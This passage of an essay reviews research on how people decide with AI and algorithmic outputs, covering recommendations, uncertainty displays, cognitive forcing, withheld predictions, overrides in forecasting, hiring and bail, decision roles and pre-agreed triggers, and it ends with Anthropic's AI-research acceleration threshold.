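Some people, however, want to be told what to do. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an emergency physician who saw the label "medium risk" asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" The researchers then gave 35 clinicians simulated cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. When clinicians saw an AI summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI support. The summary alone did not clearly improve decisions. Neither display changed how long clinicians took.

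This is weaker support for recommendations than it seems. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, and the recommendation appeared only at the end of each case. Among answers clinicians settled before that point, 64 percent were correct in the recommendation condition and 55 percent in the summary condition, although the displays were the same until then. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times in the whole experiment.

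It is also uncertain how far the GPT-2 results apply to current systems, which write their own explanations and can argue for a course of action. The agent in the coin-flip trial did this, but the trial had no purely descriptive version for comparison. Newer models may also turn cautious medical guidelines into definite advice, a concern raised in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. Guideline panels sometimes label a recommendation weak because patients' values differ, so dropping the label would remove the patient's choice.

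### One figure, a range or a probability

A description can still leave out what a person needs to decide. Suppose a road manager can salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if they freeze. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing exceeds 17 percent. The forecast gives a low of 34°F, two degrees above freezing, but not the size of its likely error. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the chance of freezing is 9 percent and the manager should save the money. If the standard deviation is four degrees, the chance is 31 percent and the manager should salt.

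In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked participants to decide whether to salt roads. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low, and some also saw an estimate of uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both. People who saw the uncertainty estimate trusted the forecast more and made better decisions, both when salting was needed and when it wasn't. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature became reluctant to act on them, but the uncertainty estimate reduced that effect.

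Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice with an uncertainty estimate produced the best results. This suggests that a recommendation does less harm, and perhaps some good, when people can see how strong the case for it is. However, the road managers in the experiment knew what salting and a penalty would cost them, and a probability is less useful to someone who hasn't worked out how high it must be before they act.

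Ranges can also help, but readers may misinterpret them. In 2013, Sonia Savelli and Joslyn found that when they drew the uncertainty around a temperature forecast as a bar, some people mistook its ends for the day's high and low. Written ranges did not cause this confusion. At Grand Forks, many people took 47.5 and 49 feet for a minimum and a maximum. Writing "an 80 percent chance of a low between 29 and 39°F" is safer, although the road manager would still have to work out the chance of a freeze.

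An AI system's advice may also depend on whether a probability is worded as a gain or a loss, such as a 90 percent chance of survival or a 10 percent chance of death. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven language models on high-stakes questions that presented the same probabilities both ways. The change of wording moved the recommendation into a different category in 32.4 percent of the sets of questions. Most of these changes were less drastic than a reversal between yes and no, which was rare. Someone could check for this by asking the question both ways, though they would have a second answer to read.

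### Adding an explanation

Designers have long hoped that explanations would help people recognise bad advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether they do with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements and explained how each would affect carbohydrates and flavour.

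In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the AI's list with the photograph. But when people saw the wrong suggestion and its explanation straight away, about 64 percent chose the suggested ingredient and only 8 percent identified the right one to remove, compared with 49 percent of people working without AI.

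The AI raised the share of correctly identified ingredients from 42 to 56 percent across all questions, but its explanations did not stop people from accepting its errors. Buçinca and her colleagues argue that people form a general impression of how competent the system is and rarely examine each explanation. An explanation can strengthen that impression even when its content should raise doubts.

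Explanations also take time to read. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some saw only the AI's estimate, while others also saw the evidence for and against it. The evidence lengthened the average decision from 41 seconds to 57 without improving accuracy.

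A plain warning may protect people from relying too much on a model, with less delay than other methods. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of ways to guide people's reliance on language models. Disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the models appropriately. Other methods could reduce excessive reliance but slowed decisions.

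### Deciding before seeing the output

If people don't examine explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they accept an answer. One way is *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of showing people an AI's suggestion. One group gave an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people with these designs followed the suggestion 48 percent of the time, down from 64 percent. They chose correctly 27 percent of the time, up from 8 percent, but still far less often than people who had no AI.

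Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. If the same effects held for an AI that was wrong only 5 percent of the time, forcing would reduce overall accuracy by nearly four points. This estimate is rough because the averages are rounded, but it shows why forcing suits systems that often make mistakes better than those that rarely do.

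Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more from them on the full task of removing one ingredient and choosing its replacement. When the AI was wrong, these people's success rate rose from 2 to 11 percent. Other people's rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a trial with doctors. The trial asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe all the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change their minds.

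The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90 percent in the first block of ten recordings to 60 percent, then 50 percent and finally zero. Across both groups, participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Making participants answer before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance overall. In the last block, those who answered first ended up with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

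Several differences between the experiments could explain why forcing reduced errors with meals but not with heart sounds. A person who looked again at a meal could see that the AI had missed the bread, but someone who replayed a faint heart sound might be no more certain than before. The heart-sound AI also gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal and a picture of the sound, with no list of findings to check.

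The doctors had also heard that the AI was 96 percent accurate. If it really were, and a doctor were right 75 percent of the time with errors independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in about 89 percent of their disagreements. A doctor who formed a careful opinion and then abandoned it would therefore be acting sensibly on false information. Answering first helps the doctor notice a disagreement, but not determine who is right.

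Participants could have detected the problem from the number of disagreements. On the same assumptions, the doctor and a 96 percent accurate AI should disagree on about three recordings in ten. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they would disagree on seven or eight in ten. Yet only three people in each group said afterwards, unprompted, that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable. In the group that answered first, the accuracy of unaided answers held steady while confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI.

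The poor result in the last block needs some caution because each group had only 24 people. The researchers had also deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they could not tell how much of the result came from the mismatch. But the trial gives little reason to expect forcing alone to protect people from a failing system. A more reliable benefit of forcing may be a record of independent answers, which a hospital could compare with the AI's to detect a fault that individual doctors miss.

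Forcing is also poorly suited to urgent work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites two experiments in which people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. In a third, people under time pressure responded faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the advice before deciding. A 30-second wait on each of 200 benefit claims would add 100 minutes to the day.

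### Withholding doubtful outputs

A system that can identify which of its answers are doubtful could withhold them to avoid misleading people. Engineers call this *selective prediction*. When testing it, they have often assumed that people decide as they would have without any AI when the system withholds an answer.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. One group of clinicians saw every score, while for the other group the system withheld scores likely to cause harm and displayed "the model defers to you".

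The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its score, about 89 percent of which were wrong.

| Result | No AI | All scores shown | Doubtful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back almost to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Out of 100 patients who needed a particular treatment, 42 would not get it, 11 more than without the AI. The researchers note that missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one for this condition, so the average accuracy could hide an increase in the more harmful error.

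Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a withheld score did not mean this. The scores they could see may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people.

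The method probably looks better in the study than it would in practice, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. A working system would have to rely on signs of its own uncertainty, so it would sometimes show a confident mistake or withhold a useful answer.

### Showing the case for each option

A system can present the evidence for several answers instead of withholding one. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI* to replace systems that recommend an answer and then defend it. Evaluative AI helps people explore the likely options by showing the evidence for and against each one. A doctor might see the evidence for and against pneumonia, then the same for heart failure, without the system naming a diagnosis.

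*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea with 302 people who had to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. When the AI was wrong, the first group chose its answer in 74 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the second group. The second group took no longer and made slightly better probability estimates. But when the AI was right, they chose a different answer more often, in 24 percent of cases compared with 18 percent for the first group.

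The AI was wrong about half of the houses, so people in the experiment had many chances to benefit from ignoring it. If it had been wrong only 10 percent of the time and people had behaved in the same way, showing all the evidence would have prevented about two wrong choices in every 100 and caused about six. It would have prevented as many wrong choices as it caused if the AI had been wrong about 24 percent of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction of "high" might choose "low" when the right answer is "medium".

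A third group saw the evidence for the AI's predicted price without knowing which price it supported. When the AI's prediction was correct, they chose a different price 41 percent of the time. Hiding the recommendation was therefore not enough, and people also needed to see how the evidence related to each option.

In Kornowicz's income experiment, people who could open the evidence for and against a high income made the least accurate estimates on average, worse even than people without AI, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who worked alone or saw only the AI's probability. At that rate, someone evaluating 200 benefit claims a day would need an extra 35 minutes.

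The results may differ partly because the house-price system displayed its evidence automatically, while participants in the income experiment had to press buttons to see it. Only 63 percent did so for every person they assessed. When asked how they had decided, participants using the system mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. The system was meant to make people think harder, but they may have relied on it for some of their thinking.

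Both experiments used members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, whereas Miller had in mind important and relatively rare decisions. He accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation has to make many decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also considers evaluative AI better suited to experts who have time to explore their options. A hospital panel choosing between two operations fits that description better than an official who has 2.4 minutes per claim.

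### Tools that question the user

Evaluative AI gives people more evidence but doesn't prompt them to explain how they interpreted it. In 2022 Cornelissen, van Eerdt and colleagues proposed a *reflection machine*, which asks people about their reasoning to keep them involved in a decision. For example, it might ask a doctor which test result would change the diagnosis, or a judge why one fact mattered more than another. The researchers built a prototype that could respond to decisions in medicine and law. It showed that such a tool was feasible, but not that it improved anyone's judgment.

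*Reflection Before Action* (2025) offers some evidence on how people respond to this kind of questioning. Forty people discussed a personal decision with a conversational agent before making it. Most welcomed the help, but in a questionnaire afterwards they did not explicitly acknowledge that their thinking might have been narrow. The study examined how people reflected but did not test whether they made better decisions.

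A reflection machine's questions take time to answer, and people may soon give routine replies if it asks the same ones in every case. People may also repeat the system's arguments, as most analysts did in the coin-flip trial, so it would be better to ask the questions before people see those arguments.

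## When overriding the output helps and when it harms

Making people think before they accept an output helps only if they then reject mostly wrong outputs, which is hard when the program is usually right. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 invoices into valid and invalid and gets 900 right. A clerk who reverses 50 of its answers does more good than harm only if more than 25 of them were wrong. A clerk who picked the 50 at random would correct about five errors and create about 45. To do more good than harm, the clerk has to pick invoices where errors are more than five times as common as usual. If the program were right 98 percent of the time, errors would have to be more than 25 times as common as usual among the invoices picked.

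Researchers who studied company, court and government records have found that staff mostly don't manage this, but the exceptions help to explain why.

### Sales forecasts and car parts

Planners at companies that supply shops and factories often adjust a computer's forecast of demand. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies with what customers then bought. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers took as a sign of optimism.

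Large changes to a forecast tend to help more than small ones, probably because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a customer has cancelled a contract, and small ones when they are only tinkering. This is surprising because a large change is more likely to overshoot. If the computer forecasts 100 and customers buy 120, a planner who adds five improves the forecast, while one who adds 50 makes it worse.

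In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides of automated stock decisions at a car-parts retailer. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. A new part has little sales history for software to learn from, so a merchant who knows the trade has more to add.

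That advantage may apply to only a small share of a shop's products. In a 2025 experiment at a spare-parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele classed 521 of 17,476 products, about 3 percent, as growing.

### Hiring against the test

Hiring managers can meet the applicants, which gives them information a test lacks. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers who had left had stayed no more than 99 days, and training had taken up the first several weeks, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 25 percent.

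The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one ahead of a yellow or green. They followed 91,000 hires that 445 managers made after testing began. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6 percent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

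Hoffman and his colleagues found no sign that these managers' exceptions brought in more productive people, based on the roughly one hire in four whose hourly output they could see. They checked because the managers might have wanted faster workers and accepted that they might leave sooner.

The study was observational, and its records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. But the pattern held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. In some cases a manager hired a red applicant over a green one, then hired the green applicant later. Those green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer than the red ones.

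### Judges and bail

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Judges there are legally supposed to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests. A program scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and judges can override it for any reason.

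Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court's rota assigns judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' records to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge's decisions with those the program would have made if it had released the same share of defendants. This comparison measures how well judges chose whom to release, not how many they released.

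On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and her colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program, and that 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the city had released everyone. Per 100 defendants, that is about 13.2 cases of misconduct under the judges and 14.7 with no detention, so jailing 17 people prevented only about 1.5 cases. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so this calculation and the comparison with random choice are less certain than the comparison with the program.

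The other 10 percent of judges did better than the program. The researchers split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group and found that both used the facts in the risk score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

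### When the score is wrong

In the most encouraging of these studies, call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were dealing with a software fault. These workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, the fault made the software misread some records, often as zeros, so some scores were too low or too high.

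*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases that the software placed in the top category, but only 57 percent of those it placed there by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of cases whose corrected score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigations in the underestimated group led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15 percent in the others.

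Still, the workers investigated most of the cases that the software had wrongly flagged. The researchers judged them mainly against the tool's corrected score, so the study is better evidence that people can make up for a broken tool than that they can outperform a working one.

The workers could still open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues point out that people who start work after a tool arrives may not have the same skill. The score also covered only one kind of consideration, so a worker who thought it perfectly accurate could still decide against an investigation.

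### Experiments that also tested the AI alone

Studies of a single workplace can't show how common these results are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

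The results depended a great deal on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. They detected fake reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

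In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. This fits the invoice example, where a clerk has to know which answers are unusually likely to be wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held despite a large change in technology. The margins of error overlap too much to tell whether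 the shortfall has grown.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers did only small checks of the AI agents' work themselves. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Where AI now outperforms people by more than it did then, the 2024 results suggest that overriding it does more harm.

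### What good overrides have in common

The people who improved on an output usually had a relevant fact that the software lacked. The merchants knew about new parts, and the call workers could see the correct records. But extra information doesn't always help, because a vivid detail can feel like inside knowledge even when it has no bearing on the outcome. The weaker judges, for instance, put too much weight on whether a defendant had an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct.

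Feedback would help people learn when overriding helps and when it harms, but many get very little. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to another judge. The lack of feedback may be why more experienced judges did no better.

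Feedback does not correct every bias, since demand planners eventually see the sales figures and still adjust forecasts upwards too often. Companies may not use those figures well. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which combined a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting adjustments. None of these studies varied the feedback people received, so its effect on overrides is only a reasonable inference.

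In forecasting, the size of an adjustment is a useful clue because a large one often means that the planner has real news. A choice between release and detention has no obvious equivalent. The stronger and weaker judges overrode the program about equally often and at similar levels of risk.

All these comparisons assume that the person has the same goal the software was built for, which isn't always true, even of a sales forecast. The newspaper seller with a 90 percent critical ratio expects to sell 100 magazines and should order 126. A planner who got that order by typing 126 into the forecast would improve the order by making the forecast less accurate. Some of the upward adjustments that look like optimism could be clumsy attempts to avoid running out of stock.

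### Two judges with the same forecast

A bail decision shows why differing aims matter most in judging an override. Suppose a program perfectly estimates each of 100 defendants' chance of misconduct. Judges A and B both accept its estimates, but they disagree with its designers, and with each other, about how much risk justifies detention.

| | Program | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detains when the chance of misconduct exceeds | 30% | 20% | 50% |
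| 60 defendants with a 10% chance | Release | Release | Release |
| 20 defendants with a 25% chance | Release | Detain | Release |
| 10 defendants with a 40% chance | Detain | Detain | Release |
| 10 defendants with a 60% chance | Detain | Detain | Detain |
| Expected misconduct among those released | 11 of 80 (14%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| People detained who would have caused no trouble | 10 | 25 | 4 |

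Judge A overrides the program 20 times and Judge B 10 times, but neither predicted anything better or worse than the program. Compared with A, Judge B accepts nine more cases of misconduct and keeps 21 more harmless people out of jail, so counting only misconduct would make A's overrides look good and B's look bad. A's threshold implies that one case of misconduct is as bad as four needless detentions, while B's implies that the two are equally bad. More data on defendants would not show which judge is right, because they disagree about how much each kind of error matters.

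Better data could settle a disagreement about the prediction itself. If B had released the 40 percent group because B thought their real chance was 15 percent, the group's later conduct would show that B was wrong. An override can reject either the output's prediction or the value judgment that turns it into a recommendation, but a record of outcomes can test only the prediction.

Angelova and her colleagues designed their method to account for differences in how many defendants judges release. The program can be set to release 60 defendants, as Judge A does, or 90, as Judge B does. Most judges did worse than the program at the same release rate, so their strictness or leniency doesn't explain the result.

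But the method assumes that each judge applies the same risk threshold to everybody. A judge who released a single parent with a 40 percent risk and detained someone without children at 25 percent would look like a poor forecaster, even if the judge knew both risks and wanted to protect the children. The law in this city rules out such aims, and the researchers found similar results when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society or looked at groups of defendants separately. They accept that a judge with other aims might fall short of the legal mandate without predicting badly. They note that the problem is harder at sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims and a program often reflects only some of them.

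A judge can still be wrong about values. Weighing a Black defendant's liberty less than a white defendant's is indefensible, however accurate the forecast. The decision right over the threshold may also belong to someone else. If the legislature had set it at 30 percent, Judge B would have no right to use 50. These are moral and legal objections, and people have to argue for them on those grounds.

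### The case for removing discretion

The bail study supplies most of a strong argument for letting the program decide. It estimates that automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. Automation would also make the decisions more consistent. The judges' estimated release rates ran from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent, and the rota determined which judge each defendant saw. For at least 25 in every 100 defendants, release therefore depended on whether they saw the most lenient judge or the strictest. A program would give two people with the same file the same answer, and it would not become stricter because of the previous day's hearing. About two thirds of the judges also produced racial disparities at least as large as the program's among defendants with the same risk.

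Public pressure does not seem to make judges use the program more effectively. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a contested election, the judges facing it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

A court would find it hard to keep discretion only for its best judges. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict their results in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The court would also have to take discretion away from most of its judges.

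One argument for overrides is that people catch faults, as they did in Allegheny County. Without discretion, the software fault there would have misdirected every case it touched. This benefit is real, but overrides can do more harm than good if faults are rare. Suppose they add 2.4 percentage points of misconduct while a program works and prevent 6 points while it is broken. They then reduce misconduct overall only if the program is broken more than about 29 percent of the time. Checking the software's inputs automatically would probably protect against faults with less harm.

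The better reply is that automation moves discretion to whoever chooses the threshold and the outcome to predict. Someone still decides that 30 percent is too much risk, without ever meeting a defendant. Supporters of automation can answer, largely correctly, that this is an improvement, because a legislature or court can debate one public threshold and apply it to everyone instead of leaving Judges A and B to apply their own in private. Overrides based on values are the ones that outcome data cannot be used to prove wrong, but they are also the hardest to reconcile with equal treatment when officials have different values.

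That is a good reason not to let individual judges set the general threshold, but a weaker reason to forbid them from departing from it in a particular case. Equal treatment means treating people alike when they are alike in the ways that matter, and a risk score compares only their risk. That may be enough where the law allows a judge to consider only misconduct, but at sentencing, two people with the same chance of reoffending may have done very different things.

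## Organisational practices that keep choices explicit

A court that lets judges depart from a general threshold in particular cases needs to know when and why they do so. A hospital that plans its beds with a model has the same need. Most practices for meeting this need come from managers and consultants, though researchers have tested parts of a few.

### Naming people before the output arrives

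Before anyone runs the model, an organisation can write down who will decide, which adviser is responsible for the figures, and who may change the assumptions behind them. People often leave out the last. In the plan for a home-care service, a finance director who could pay for only 30 carers might make 30 look sufficient by lowering the assumed travel time. The decider should be free to ask how shorter journeys would change the answer, but only the person authorised to change assumptions should be able to alter the official travel time.

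The best-known scheme for assigning decision roles is RAPID, from the consultancy Bain & Company. *Who Has the D?* (Rogers and Blenko, 2006) describes its five roles, and the "D" stands for the power to decide. The last column below applies these roles to models, which the article does not discuss.

| Role | What the person does | Where a model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Gathers facts and views, then proposes one course of action or several | It can draft or rank options, but a named person puts the proposal forward |
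| Agree | Must approve the proposal before it moves ahead | Software that blocks a payment has this effect, so someone must be able to lift the block |
| Perform | Carries out the decision | It can carry out steps within set limits |
| Input | Supplies relevant facts, which the recommender must consider but need not follow | Forecasts, scores and capacity estimates belong here |
| Decide | Commits the organisation and answers for the result | None. If a rule acts automatically, whoever set the rule holds this role |

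People do not perform the roles in the order of the letters. Someone who vetoes a proposal must work out an alternative with the recommender or take the dispute to the decider. Only a few people should have a veto. Rogers and Blenko trace most delays to three faults: nobody knows who decides, too many people can veto, or too many people give input.

The main example of RAPID is a capacity decision at the drug company Wyeth. In late 2000 Wyeth wanted to build a plant in Dublin for Enbrel, an arthritis drug. It was the company's largest capital investment, and peak demand was hard to estimate. Once senior executives had approved the plant, Cavan Redmond, who ran the biotech division, received the right to make many later decisions about Enbrel, though the executives kept a veto over some sensitive issues. He took input from managers in forecasting, manufacturing, finance and other departments.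 In RAPID's terms, the demand forecast was input, and Redmond had to answer for what the company did with it.

The case is weak evidence that RAPID works. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* suggests that RAPID got the plant moving, but in the longer account Wyeth went from a first look to implementation in six months, and its executives saw the need for new roles partway through. Bain also sells advice on RAPID, and none of its examples has a comparison group.

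People do not always keep to the roles they are assigned. At Intel, a strategic planner received the right to decide which products a group would develop, but some product managers with only an input role kept second-guessing the planner's choices, according to a Forbes post by three Bain partners. A model can also come to have more influence than its assigned role allows. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, describes organisations that expected professionals to start from a system's recommendation, and a chart of decision roles might still list such a system under "input".

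The Uncertainty Project's *RAPID® Framework* warns that groups using RAPID can also anchor on the first recommendation and discount the other options. It suggests the nominal group technique, in which people write down their own ideas before discussing anyone else's.

### Choosing the trigger before the flood

When a decision will be urgent, people can make it in advance by agreeing on a trigger. In forecast-based aid, for example, humanitarian agencies agree on the forecast probability that will trigger action, the sum of money to be spent and the actions to take, so that nobody has to negotiate during a flood.

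In 2020 the United Nations humanitarian office used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Agencies would prepare if a global flood model showed a more than 50 percent chance of a flow seen about once in five years. They would act if the national forecasting centre then predicted, five days ahead, that the river would rise at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second a week later. The UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million, some of which went to families as cash payments of about $53.

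People had already chosen the 50 percent probability, the size of flood and the form of aid. To see what choosing a probability involves, suppose there are 40 flood seasons, and a well-calibrated forecast puts the chance of a severe flood at 10 percent in 20 of them, 40 percent in ten, 60 percent in six and 80 percent in four.

| Release money when the chance exceeds | Releases | Releases before a flood | Releases without a flood | Floods without early aid |
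|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

Lowering the trigger from 50 to 30 percent leads to releases before four more floods, but also to six more unnecessary releases. The agreement allows for some releases that no flood follows, and the agencies should publish the expected number of these false alarms along with the trigger so that donors understand this.

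Ashley Pople and colleagues studied the Bangladesh payments in 2021. Families who received the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families the programme had not reached. Three months later they were still eating better. This is good evidence that early cash is better than no cash. The study did not compare an agreed trigger with a committee that met as the flood approached, so the main argument for the trigger is that it saves time.

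### A threshold met by expectation

Other triggers leave much more to judgment when the time comes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* identifies AI capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one way to meet this threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

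In an amended prospectus for its share offering, filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

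Applying the twofold threshold requires judgments about how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the increase came from AI rather than from more staff or computing power. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR thought it plausible that it had.

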